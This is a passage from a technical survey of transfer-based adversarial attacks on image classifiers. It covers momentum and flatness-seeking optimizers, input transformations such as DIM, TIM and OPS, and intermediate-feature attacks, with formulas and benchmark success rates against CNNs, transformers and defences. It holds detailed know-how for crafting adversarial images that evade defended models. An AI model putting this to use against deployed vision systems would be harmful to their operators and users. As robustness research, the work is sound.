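with the usual budget on the adversarial image. The inner problem looks for the added noise n that does most to undo the attack. RAP approximates it with several sign steps that lower the loss, calculates the gradient at the point it reaches, and uses that gradient to update the adversarial image. It then discards the noise and starts again.

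RAP's inner search takes a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues ran 400 steps and switched on the inner search only after about 100, because it slightly reduced success early in the attack. For most attacks, their settings imply eight inner steps for each later update, so each of those updates takes nine gradient evaluations and the full attack takes about 2,800 per image.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalized steepness directly. Their method, PGN, subtracts λ times the length of the gradient from the loss, so it favours images where the loss is high and the slope is small. Following this new objective requires the gradient

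$$g - \lambda H \frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

where g is the ordinary gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For a benchmark image, H would have more than 22 billion entries. PGN avoids it by calculating a second gradient, g*, a short distance h downhill. The difference (g − g*)/h approximates the product of H and the direction g/‖g‖₂, so the expression becomes

$$(1 - \delta)\,g + \delta\,g^*, \qquad \delta = \lambda / h.$$

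Ge and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which weights the two gradients equally. PGN does this at 20 random neighbours and averages the results, so each step takes 40 gradient evaluations and a ten-step attack takes 400. The neighbours can differ from the current image by up to 48 levels per pixel, three times the perturbation budget, so it is hard to call the sampled region the immediate surroundings of a maximum.

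Before adding the 20-neighbour average, Ge and colleagues tested a simpler penalty calculated at one random neighbour per step. This penalty raised the average attack success rate on seven unseen models by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM.

MEF (maximin expected flatness) comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024). Like RAP, it is designed to raise the loss in the worst part of the neighbourhood. According to Wang and colleagues, it approximates that part by sampling neighbours selectively and reuses gradients from the outer problem to update the inner one. Reusing them avoids much of the separate search that makes RAP slow.

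### Results on the common benchmark

The original experiments mostly used Inception networks as both surrogates and targets. The common benchmark, which uses a ResNet-50 surrogate, covers a wider range of models. The success rates, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | AT | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
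| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 15.4 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 87.8 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

MEF raises success on ViT from 7.5% to 68.4% with the same surrogate and budget. I-FGSM's poor results on transformers are therefore due in large part to the attack itself, and less to the difference in architecture than they first appeared to be. The choice of attack matters less against the adversarially trained model, AT, whose error rate rises by less than ten points between the weakest attack and the strongest. PGN does slightly better than MEF on this model.

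Averages can hide large differences between targets. RAP and VMI-FGSM are less than a point apart on average, but RAP leads by 17 points on VGG-16 and trails by 8 on ViT. NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 8 points in transfer between two Inception networks, but it leads by only about 2 on average across the twelve targets, and most of that lead comes from the CNNs.

The benchmark results also suggest that sampling neighbours matters more to PGN's performance than penalising the gradient norm, although the three attacks compared here differ in other ways too. GNP, another gradient-norm penalty, averages 43.6%, and Wang and colleagues mention no sampling of neighbours in their description of it. GRA, which averages neighbours' gradients and damps pixels whose sign keeps changing, reaches 67.9% without an explicit penalty on steepness. PGN combines sampling with a penalty and scores 70.6%.

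Flatness could still be the cause. The average gradient over a neighbourhood is also the gradient of the average loss there, so an attack that follows it already favours broad regions of high loss over narrow peaks.

Newer methods often do worse than older ones. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the benchmark have lower averages than it does, which Wang and colleagues see as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers. Differences in computation explain part of the pattern. IE-FGSM averages only two gradients per step and scores 43.1%, which compares well with MI-FGSM but poorly with VMI-FGSM, which uses 21. But using more gradients does not guarantee a better result. EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along the previous direction, 11 in Ge and colleagues' settings, and scores 54.7%, two points above VMI-FGSM.

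### Does faster convergence improve transfer?

Wang and colleagues conclude from earlier work that optimizers that converge faster to a maximum of the surrogate's loss also produce adversarial examples that transfer better. Some of the evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared attacks of 4 to 16 steps. NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of steps and needed fewer steps to match its success rate. The comparison doesn't show whether NI-FGSM increases the surrogate's loss faster or moves toward a better maximum.

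In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a similar case for Adam, an optimizer widely used to train neural networks. Adam divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, which speeds up movement along dimensions with small gradients. Yin and colleagues had to drop the sign function because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so the attack would have moved in the same direction as MI-FGSM. They also shortened the steps over time to improve convergence. Their attack, AI-FGM, fooled Inception-v4 on 60.7% of images, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM.

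This gain of 6.4 points is smaller than the variation in the baseline's score between experiments. With the same surrogate, target, budget, decay factor and number of steps, MI-FGSM scored 43.6% in Wang and He's experiment, 48.8% in Dong and colleagues' and 54.3% in Yin and colleagues'. Each team drew its own 1,000 images. The comparison within Yin and colleagues' experiment is still valid, but a gain of this size may not carry over to another setup. AI-FGTM, a different attack based on Adam, averages 36.3% on the common benchmark, below MI-FGSM.

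Other results contradict the claim more directly. I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time within ten steps, yet it has the lowest average of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. RAP converges more slowly than the attacks it builds on and starts out slightly behind them, but later overtakes them. Wang and He took their idea from methods that reduce variance to speed up training, but said their own goal was better transfer, not faster convergence.

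Fast convergence can improve transfer when an attack has only ten steps to find a good region, but it does not always do so. Success rates on the surrogate cannot show whether it helps, because nearly every iterative method scores close to 100% there. A better test would compare the attacks' success rates on the target models when they have reached the same loss on the surrogate.

### Replacing the sign function

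Nearly all of these attacks inherited the sign function from FGSM. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out that taking the sign is the same as dividing each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value. I-FGSM therefore gives every pixel its own step size, based only on the current gradient. An optimizer that follows only signs can fail to converge even on some simple convex problems, where any local optimum is also the global one.

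Their attack, AdaMI, keeps MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient and replaces the sign with a scale that has a longer memory. For each pixel value i, it calculates

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,(g_{t+1,i})^2$$

and moves the pixel in proportion to g divided by the square root of v, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam-style attacks usually calculate v from the raw gradients, while AdaMI uses the accumulated ones. The "adaptive matrix" of the title is a diagonal matrix holding these scales.

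In the two-pixel example, the accumulated gradients were (0.6, 0.4) and then (0.4, 1.2). With β = 0.5 and the small constant left out, v after the second step is (0.17, 0.76). The two pixels move in the ratio 0.97 to 1.38, so the second pixel, whose gradients had the same sign in both steps, moves about 1.4 times as far as the first. MI-FGSM would have moved both by the same amount. AdaMI's steps can exceed the budget, so it has to clip the image after each one. Its step size doesn't depend on the total number of steps, so the attacker can decide when to stop during the run.

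Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the best possible rate on convex problems. An image classifier's loss is not convex in the pixels, so the proof does not apply to real attacks, and even convergence on the surrogate would not ensure transfer. They also report that AdaNCS, which adds the same scaling to the existing attack NCS, transfers better than any other optimization-based attack they know of. Wang and colleagues' benchmark omits both AdaMI and AdaNCS but includes AdaMSI-FGM, an earlier attempt to fix non-convergence by replacing the sign with adaptive steps. AdaMSI-FGM averages 39.9%, almost the same as NI-FGSM.

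## Transforming the image before each gradient

The attacks in the previous section calculate gradients at the current image or at copies with small changes to individual pixels. An attacker can also change the whole image, for example by resizing, shifting or dimming it, and calculate the gradient on the changed copy. People and most classifiers would still recognize the object. A perturbation that stops working after such a change probably depends on a quirk of the surrogate.

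Gu and colleagues write this idea as a single optimization problem:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L(f(\tau(x^{adv})), y)\big],$$

where τ is a random transformation and 𝔼 is the average over the transformations the attack might draw. At each step, the attack transforms the current image, calculates the loss, and works back through the transformation to find how each original pixel affects it. It then updates the untransformed image, which is also the one the attacker finally submits. In the common benchmark, these attacks use MI-FGSM for the update unless they come with an optimizer of their own.

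### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the diverse inputs method, DIM, in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. Their images were 299 by 299 pixels. At each step, with probability p = 0.5, DIM enlarges the image to a random side length between 299 and 329 pixels and places it at a random position on a black square of 330 by 330. Otherwise, it uses the image unchanged. There are more than 11,000 possible combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

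DIM draws only one transformation per step, so it computes no more gradients than the attack it modifies. With momentum, the running sum combines gradients from different views, which does some of the averaging in the formula. In transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images. Random resizing alone raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%. The combined gain of 49 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

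In another experiment, Xie and colleagues attacked six surrogates at once and varied the transformation probability p from 0 to 1. As p increased, the attack succeeded less often on the surrogates and more often on a seventh, unseen model, as one would expect if the transformation reduces overfitting to the surrogates.

Adding DIM to the winning entry in the NIPS 2017 untargeted contest also raised its average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%, but three of the six models in that average were also surrogates. On the three unseen defences, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. The largest gain, 24 points, was against a defence that itself resizes and pads images at random, while the gain against a denoising network was only 5 points. Transforming the image before each gradient seems to help most when the target applies a similar transformation.

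### From shifted copies to a smoothed gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted to fool defended models, which they found rely on different regions of an image than ordinary models do. Their translation-invariant method, TIM, aims to raise the loss on many shifted copies of the image:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(f(S_{ij}(x^{adv})), y\big).$$

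Here S_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, with i and j each between −k and k, and w_ij is the weight given to that shift. With k = 7 there are 225 shifted copies, and calculating a gradient for each would make every step take 225 times as much computation.

TIM avoids this by using a single gradient. Let G(z) be the gradient of the loss at an image z. By the chain rule, the gradient for one shifted copy is S₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(G(S_ij(x^adv))). In other words, the attacker shifts the image, calculates the gradient, and moves the gradient back by the same distance. Dong and colleagues then assume that a small shift barely changes the gradient, so that G(S_ij(x^adv)) ≈ G(x^adv). The total becomes

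$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S_{-i,-j}\big(G(x^{adv})\big) = W * G(x^{adv}).$$

TIM uses a weighted sum of shifted copies of one gradient, which is the convolution of that gradient with a small grid of weights, the kernel W. It therefore blurs the ordinary gradient with W and passes the result to the sign step or the momentum sum.

Suppose the gradients along a row of pixels alternate between 4 and −2, and the smoothing kernel gives a weight of ½ to each pixel and ¼ to each of its two neighbours. At a pixel with gradient 4, the smoothed value is ½ × 4 + ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × (−2) = 1. At a pixel with gradient −2, it is ½ × (−2) + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 1. The sign step therefore raises every pixel in the row, whereas without smoothing it would raise and lower alternate pixels.

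Dong and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels, which give larger shifts less weight, worked better than a uniform kernel. They chose a Gaussian kernel of 15 by 15 pixels because the attack's success against defences levelled off beyond that size. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, smoothing raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 6.9% to 25.7% against the HGD denoiser, and from 20.3% to 28.2% against a defence based on image compression.

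However, TIM's derivation works only if the gradient stays in place while the image moves, and the evidence from Dong and colleagues cannot establish this. They showed that the loss of four networks changed smoothly when they shifted images by up to 10 pixels. But if the loss stayed exactly the same under shifts, the gradient would move with the image. Moving it back would then reproduce the original gradient for every copy, and averaging would not smooth anything.

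TIM in effect sums copies of the gradient shifted relative to the image. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that perturbations often work poorly when shifted, even for the same image and model, so it is safer to think of TIM as a smoothing filter than as a computationally efficient average over shifted images.

### Dimmed copies and mixed images

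The scale-invariant method, SIM, leaves the object in place and changes the brightness. Lin and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as NI-FGSM. It averages the gradients from m copies, each with half the pixel values of the one before:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{adv}/2^i), y\big).$$

With five copies, a pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5, and any perturbation at that pixel shrinks in the same proportion. The chain rule multiplies each copy's gradient by the same factor of 1/2ⁱ, with i running from 0 to 4, so the darker copies contribute less unless the surrogate's loss is steeper at those copies. A ten-step attack with five copies takes 50 gradient evaluations.

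Admix adds a faint trace of another photograph. In place of x^adv, it uses

$$x^{adv} + \eta\, x',$$

where x′ is a randomly chosen image from a different category and η is small. If η = 0.2, a pixel value of 120 in the original and 200 in the added image become 160. The attack keeps the original label y, since the added image makes up only a small part of the mixture. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) describes Admix as an extension of SIM, so its gains over DIM do not come from mixing alone. Mixing exposes the attack to features of other categories, which may stop it from relying on the exact contrast between an object and its original background. A large η would leave two objects in the picture, and the original label would no longer describe it well.

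### Local and learned transformations

Later methods change different parts of the image in different ways. The spectrum simulation method (SSM, or SSA in some papers) alters the image's frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform to write the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, then randomly changes their strengths using Gaussian noise and converts the result back into pixels. The resulting copies show the same scene with different amounts of coarse and fine detail.

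Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. According to Wang and colleagues, the aim is to make different models rely on more similar regions of the image. DeCoWA warps the image elastically, limiting the distortion so that the object stays recognizable. Unlike resizing the whole image, both methods change the relative positions of its parts, which makes it harder for the attack to depend on those positions.

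The choice of transformations can also be learned during the attack. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T, which keeps a list of operations and a probability of choosing each one. At every step, it samples several combinations, averages their gradients, updates the image, and adjusts the probabilities. The reasoning is that the best transformation may change as the image changes, so a fixed one limits the attack. L2T treats the choice as a reinforcement-learning problem. Solving fully for the best probabilities would be slow, so it approximates them with a single update per step.

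Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, think of transformations as changes to the surrogate. The combination f(τ(x)) takes an image and returns scores, as f does, so it counts as a slightly different model. Averaging over transformations therefore resembles attacking many related surrogates, which *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) calls an "implicit ensemble". The analogy is limited because these models all have the same weights and may share blind spots.

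Guo and colleagues' attack, OPS, combines transformations with the neighbour sampling used by VMI-FGSM and PGN. At each step, it makes several copies of the current image and adds random noise to each, with maximum sizes from 0.5 to 3 times the perturbation budget. It passes each noisy copy through several random chains of one to four operations, drawn from ordinary data augmentations, SIM's scaling and DIM's resizing and padding. It then averages the resulting gradients with the gradient of the unaltered image.

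### Results on the common benchmark

The success rates in the common benchmark, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| TIM | 57.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 38.8 | 33.9 |
| SIM | 70.2 | 24.5 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 43.5 |
| Admix | 79.9 | 32.5 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
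| SSM | 88.8 | 50.7 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| BSR | 96.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 59.8 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 63.2 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

Changing parts of the image separately, or combining several operations, generally works better than making a single change to the whole image. DeCoWA even fools VGG-16 more often (98.7%) than it fools its own surrogate (92.6%). Wang and colleagues conclude that input transformations often outperform the gradient-based methods in the previous section, but MEF, one of those methods, has a higher average (77.5%) than every transformation attack except OPS.

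OPS leads L2T by almost 15 points, but it can use far more computation than the older attacks. With T steps, N_p transformation chains and N_e noise patterns, it takes

$$T\,(N_p N_e + 1)$$

gradient evaluations. Guo and colleagues' default of ten steps, five chains and five noise patterns takes 260, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and DIM. With ten of each the figure is 1,010, and with 30 of each it is 9,010.

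Guo and colleagues tested all three settings with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the target. OPS succeeded on 58.7% of images with 260 gradients (the default), 71.2% with 1,010 and 76.3% with 9,010. DeCoWA reached 56.1% and L2T 51.6%. OPS led the next-best method by only 2.6 points at its default setting, and most of its larger lead at the other two settings came from extra samples. On DenseNet-121, another CNN, the default setting scored slightly below an older transformation attack.

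Computation explains only part of the difference, since PGN takes 400 gradients in its usual form but scored only 32.5% on ViT in the same test. The choice of transformations also matters. At small budgets, DIM and its extension DEM did better than OPS for the same running time. Guo and colleagues argue that this is because most operations in the OPS pool are less effective than DIM's resizing, which a small sample may miss.

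The benchmark also suggests that the number of copies matters. DEM and DIM use similar transformations, but DEM averages over several copies with different resizing factors and scores 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM. OPS scores 91.2%, but the paper does not give its gradient count because Wang and colleagues keep each attack's detailed settings in their software. OPS can produce highly transferable images, but it is unclear how much of its lead would remain if every attack used the same number of gradients.

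### Why smoothing can both help and hurt

TIM's average success rate is almost the same as MI-FGSM's, but TIM does worse on undefended targets and better on defences. Average success falls from 34.3% to 31.1% over the seven undefended targets and rises from 31.5% to 37.7% over the five defences. Some individual targets change much more, with success falling from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin and rising from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure.

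The row of pixels with alternating gradients of 4 and −2 shows how smoothing could do both. Suppose a linear target has those same gradients. The unsmoothed perturbation raises one pixel by ε and lowers the next by ε, so each pair adds 4ε + 2ε = 6ε to the loss. The smoothed perturbation raises both pixels by ε, so each pair adds only 4ε − 2ε = 2ε. If a defence blurs the image with the same kernel before classifying it, the blur cancels the alternating perturbation, which then adds nothing to the loss. The blur leaves the uniform perturbation unchanged, so it still adds 2ε per pair.

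DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it. This does more than blur the image, but it probably destroys fine patterns more readily than broad ones. Smoothing a perturbation would then weaken it against a model that responds to fine detail and strengthen it against a defence that erases such detail.

Measurements in *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) fit this explanation. The share of the gradient spectrum in the upper half of the frequency range was 0.55 for a Swin model, 0.50 for VGG-16, 0.39 for Inception-v3 and 0.37 for a ViT. In the common benchmark, TIM does 9.1 points worse than MI-FGSM on Swin, the same on VGG-16, and slightly better on Inception-v3 and ViT. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and the two studies may have used different versions of them. Swin's gradient also changes direction sharply when the image changes by as little as 1/255,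 so a surrogate may not easily match its fine detail.

PI-FGSM provides some independent support. It uses a kernel to spread any excess perturbation at one pixel over the surrounding pixels. Like TIM, it does worse than MI-FGSM on Swin (20.6%) and much better on DiffPure (38.3%).

Kernel size may also matter. Dong and colleagues used the 15-by-15 kernel only against defences. For ordinary targets they used a 7-by-7 kernel, because ordinary models rely on similar regions and so need less smoothing, and the smaller kernel improved results in most cases. The benchmark tests one set of images on all thirteen models, so the same kernel size has to be used for ordinary and defended models. Varying the kernel size and recording success on Swin and DiffPure would show whether a change that raises success on one lowers it on the other.

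### When a transformation is too strong

Averaging over transformed copies removes some of the noise in the surrogate's gradient, but it also pushes the gradient away from its original direction. More copies reduce the noise without correcting the push. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the part of the gradient that the surrogate shares with the target has length 1, the surrogate's own noise has length s, and the transformation adds a constant sideways error of length b. If these are perpendicular and the attack averages N independent copies, the alignment with the shared direction is

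$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/N + b^2}},$$

compared with 1/√(1 + s²) for a single untransformed image. For a noisy surrogate with s = 2, the starting alignment is 0.45. Ten copies with a moderate transformation (b = 1) raise it to 0.65, but a stronger transformation (b = 2) lowers it to 0.43. For a surrogate with little noise (s = 0.3), the moderate transformation already does harm, reducing the alignment from 0.96 to 0.71.

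Jiang and Chen found that the effect of random resizing and padding depended on the surrogate model. They applied the transformation at every step and averaged the attack's success rate over four unseen ImageNet models. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success rose from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. In both cases, the transformation displaced the gradient by a little over 90% of its length. On the ordinary model, averaging 20 transformed gradients cut the variance to about 6% of a single clean gradient's. On the adversarially trained model, the clean gradient had little noise to remove and the random transformations added some, so the variance rose to about 138%.

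Resizing caused most of the harm. Averaged over several adversarially trained surrogates, it lowered success by 9.7 points, while shifting lowered it by 2.3. Resizing calculates new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which blurs the image slightly, and a gentler interpolation method roughly halved the harm. On ordinary surrogates, shifting raised success by 8.5 points and resizing by 4.4. TIM gains far less than real shifts do on the benchmark's undefended models, which is further reason to treat its kernel as a smoothing filter.

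The size of the images also affects how much transformation an attack can use. On ImageNet, transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 kept improving as Jiang and Chen raised the probability of transformation to 1. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the gain in transfer from an ordinary ResNet-18 peaked at 3.9 points with a probability of 0.4 and shrank to 0.5 points with a probability of 1.

Noise in the gradient does not predict every result. One ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, had a gradient as noisy as an ordinary model's, and averaging greatly reduced its variance, so random resizing should have helped. Instead, it lowered success on Swin by 6.6 points. Combining transformations can also have unexpected effects. Jiang and Chen added DIM to ten existing attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, and success on Swin rose slightly for nine of them but fell by 0.6 points for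 SSM. With the adversarially trained surrogate, adding DIM to SSM lowered success by 15.6 points, far more than for any other attack. Jiang and Chen had expected SSM to make the gradient more consistent, leaving less noise for DIM to remove, but they found that it made the gradient less consistent.

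## Attacking intermediate features

Optimizers and input transformations change how an attack follows the surrogate's loss, but that loss still depends only on the surrogate's final output. An attacker can instead target an earlier stage of the calculation. Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are called intermediate layers, and their numbers are called features. In a CNN, the features form grids called feature maps, each of which shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. After the second of ResNet-50's four main stages, a benchmark image is represented by 512 maps of 28 by 28, or 401,408 features. The later layers reduce these to 1,000 scores, one for each category.

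*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo et al., 2021) gives the usual argument for attacking middle layers. Early layers detect basic patterns that have little to do with the object's category. Late layers process these patterns in whatever way makes that particular model most accurate. Middle layers already separate the categories but depend less on the model's architecture than late layers do, so disrupting their features should transfer to other models more often.

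### Distance and direction

TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018, pushes the features away from those of the clean image. If f_k(x) stands for the features at layer k, TAP in outline maximizes

$$L(f(x^{adv}), y) + \lambda \sum_k \|f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\|^2 + \eta\, R(x^{adv} - x).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the squared change in the features, added up over all layers. R measures how much of the perturbation remains after blurring, so it favours smooth perturbations. The numbers λ and η set the weight of each added term. The ordinary loss also gets the attack started, because the squared distance has a gradient of zero at the clean image. (Some attacks on vision-language models do the reverse and pull an image's features toward those of another image.)

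Suppose a layer has three features, with values (4, 2, 3) for the clean image. One perturbation changes them by (0, 0, −3) and another by (−2, +1, 0). The squared distances are 9 and 5, so the first perturbation scores higher under a distance loss, even if the third feature doesn't affect the label.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested NRDM, an attack that only maximizes the feature distance at a single layer. It beat MI-FGSM on five of six other CNNs with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but did worse on all six with VGG-16. With Inception-ResNet-v2, it failed to fool even the surrogate on 23% of the images, so a large change in the features does not guarantee a wrong answer.

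ILA, the intermediate level attack, starts from an adversarial image that another attack has already finished. It measures how that image changed the features at one layer, then looks for a new image that changes them further in the same direction. In its simplest form, it maximizes

$$\big(f_k(x^{ref}) - f_k(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\big),$$

where x^ref is the finished image. If that image changed the three features by (−1, 0.5, −0.5), the two perturbations in the example score 1.5 and 2.5, and ILA prefers the second. If it changed them by (−0.5, 0, −1), the scores are 3 and 1, and ILA prefers the first. ILA therefore relies on the earlier attack to find a useful direction, and it will enlarge a change that affects only the surrogate just as readily as one that transfers.

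### Weighting features by importance

FIA, the feature importance-aware attack of Wang, Guo and colleagues, first estimates how much each feature supports the correct label. The obvious measure is the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to the feature, but on a single image this gradient is noisy and partly specific to the surrogate. FIA therefore makes N copies of the clean image, sets randomly chosen pixels in each to zero, and adds up the gradients:

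$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial f_k}.$$

Here s_y is the surrogate's score for the correct label, M_n is the nth random mask, ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and C scales the weights w to a total length of 1. FIA then minimizes the weighted sum of the adversarial image's features,

$$\sum_j w_j\, f_{k,j}(x^{adv}),$$

using MI-FGSM's updates. This lowers features that support the correct label and raises features that count against it.

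In the three-feature example, suppose the gradient on the clean image is (0.8, −0.4, 0.9), which makes the third feature look the most important. The gradients on three masked copies are (0.9, −0.5, 0.8), (0.7, −0.3, −0.9) and (0.8, −0.4, 0.1). Their sum is (2.4, −1.2, 0), where the third entry is zero because that feature's gradients cancel. Dividing the sum by its length, 2.68, gives the weights (0.89, −0.45, 0).

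The clean image's weighted sum is 0.89 × 4 − 0.45 × 2, or about 2.68. Changing the features by (0, 0, −3) doesn't affect the sum, while changing them by (−2, +1, 0) lowers it to about 0.45, so FIA favors the second perturbation. With the single-image gradient as weights, the first perturbation would have lowered the sum by 2.7 and the second by only 2.0, so the attack would have favored the first, which changes only the unreliable feature.

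Wang, Guo and colleagues used 30 masked copies, so a ten-step attack takes 40 gradient evaluations, four times as many as MI-FGSM. They also compared three losses: plain feature distance, features weighted by the single-image gradient, and features weighted by the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient worked best by a wide margin in every case, which is good evidence that masking helps, at least for transfer between CNNs.

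NAA, the neuron attribution-based attack, deals with a different weakness of gradients. Suppose the correct label's score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then levels off. If the clean image has a value of 2, the gradient there is zero, although the score depends on the feature. NAA avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x⁰, such as a black one, to the clean image:

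$$A_j = \big(f_{k,j}(x) - f_{k,j}(x^0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial f_{k,j}}\Big(x^0 + \tfrac{n}{N}(x - x^0)\Big).$$

If the feature rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path, its gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution A is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the feature's full contribution to the score. NAA uses these path averages as weights when it suppresses the adversarial image's features.

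### Beyond a fixed direction

FIA calculates its weights once, before the attack begins. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that this limits earlier feature-level attacks, because however many steps such an attack takes in the pixels, its effect is equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of importance. FIA's loss is a weighted sum of the features with fixed weights w, so its gradient with respect to the features is always w. In the example, FIA pushes the features along (−0.89, +0.45, 0) at every step, even if the third feature becomes important after the first has fallen.

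P2FA changes the features directly, several times, guided by their importance. It then inverts the altered features by searching for pixels that produce them. The perturbation budget still applies to the pixels, so the final image's features may only approximate the altered ones.

Unlike FIA, BFA (the black-box feature-driven attack) calculates its feature weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack on the surrogate, according to Wang and colleagues, who ran the common benchmark. The aim is to reduce the influence of features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models may use. This may work because a partly attacked image has already lost some of the features the surrogate relies on most, so its gradients point to other evidence for the correct label. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat features that support the label differently from those that oppose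 it, instead of adding the two together.

ILPD, or intermediate-level perturbation decay, returns to the ordinary loss but weakens the attack partway through the network. At one layer, it replaces the adversarial features with the mixture

$$\gamma f_k(x^{adv}) + (1-\gamma) f_k(x)$$

and passes this to the remaining layers. With γ = 0.5, a change of (−2, +1, 0) reaches the later layers as (−1, +0.5, 0). The attack therefore has to find a perturbation that raises the loss even at half strength. (Some targeted attacks also mix features, but to reach a chosen label.)

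### Results on the common benchmark

The average success rates, in per cent, are as follows. The CNN column leaves out the surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| ILA | 55.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
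| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 71.6 | 68.9 |

Some published averages do not match the figures they summarize. FIA's thirteen success rates average 41.0%, not the published 38.6%, and ILA's average 39.4%, not 37.7%. With these corrections, both are slightly above MI-FGSM but still far below the attacks with the highest averages. TAP is older than ILA, FIA and NAA, but its published average of 47.9% is higher than any of theirs.

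FIA's original results were much better than those in the common benchmark. In 2021 Wang, Guo and colleagues reported that it improved on the best existing attacks by an average of 9.5 points against ordinary models and 12.8 points against adversarially trained ones. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it raised success on Inception-v3 from MI-FGSM's 57.2% to 85.3%. In the common benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing MI-FGSM with FIA raises success on Inception-v3 only from 37.4% to 40.2%. Both experiments used the same budget, number of steps and kind of images.

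Differences in preprocessing probably explain little of this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, noted that the original tests of FIA and NAA resized each image to fit the target but skipped the rest of the target's normal preprocessing. When they restored the missing preprocessing in a test of I-FGSM, the targets' average accuracy rose by less than two points. The surrogate and the attack's settings, including the choice of layer, are more likely causes.

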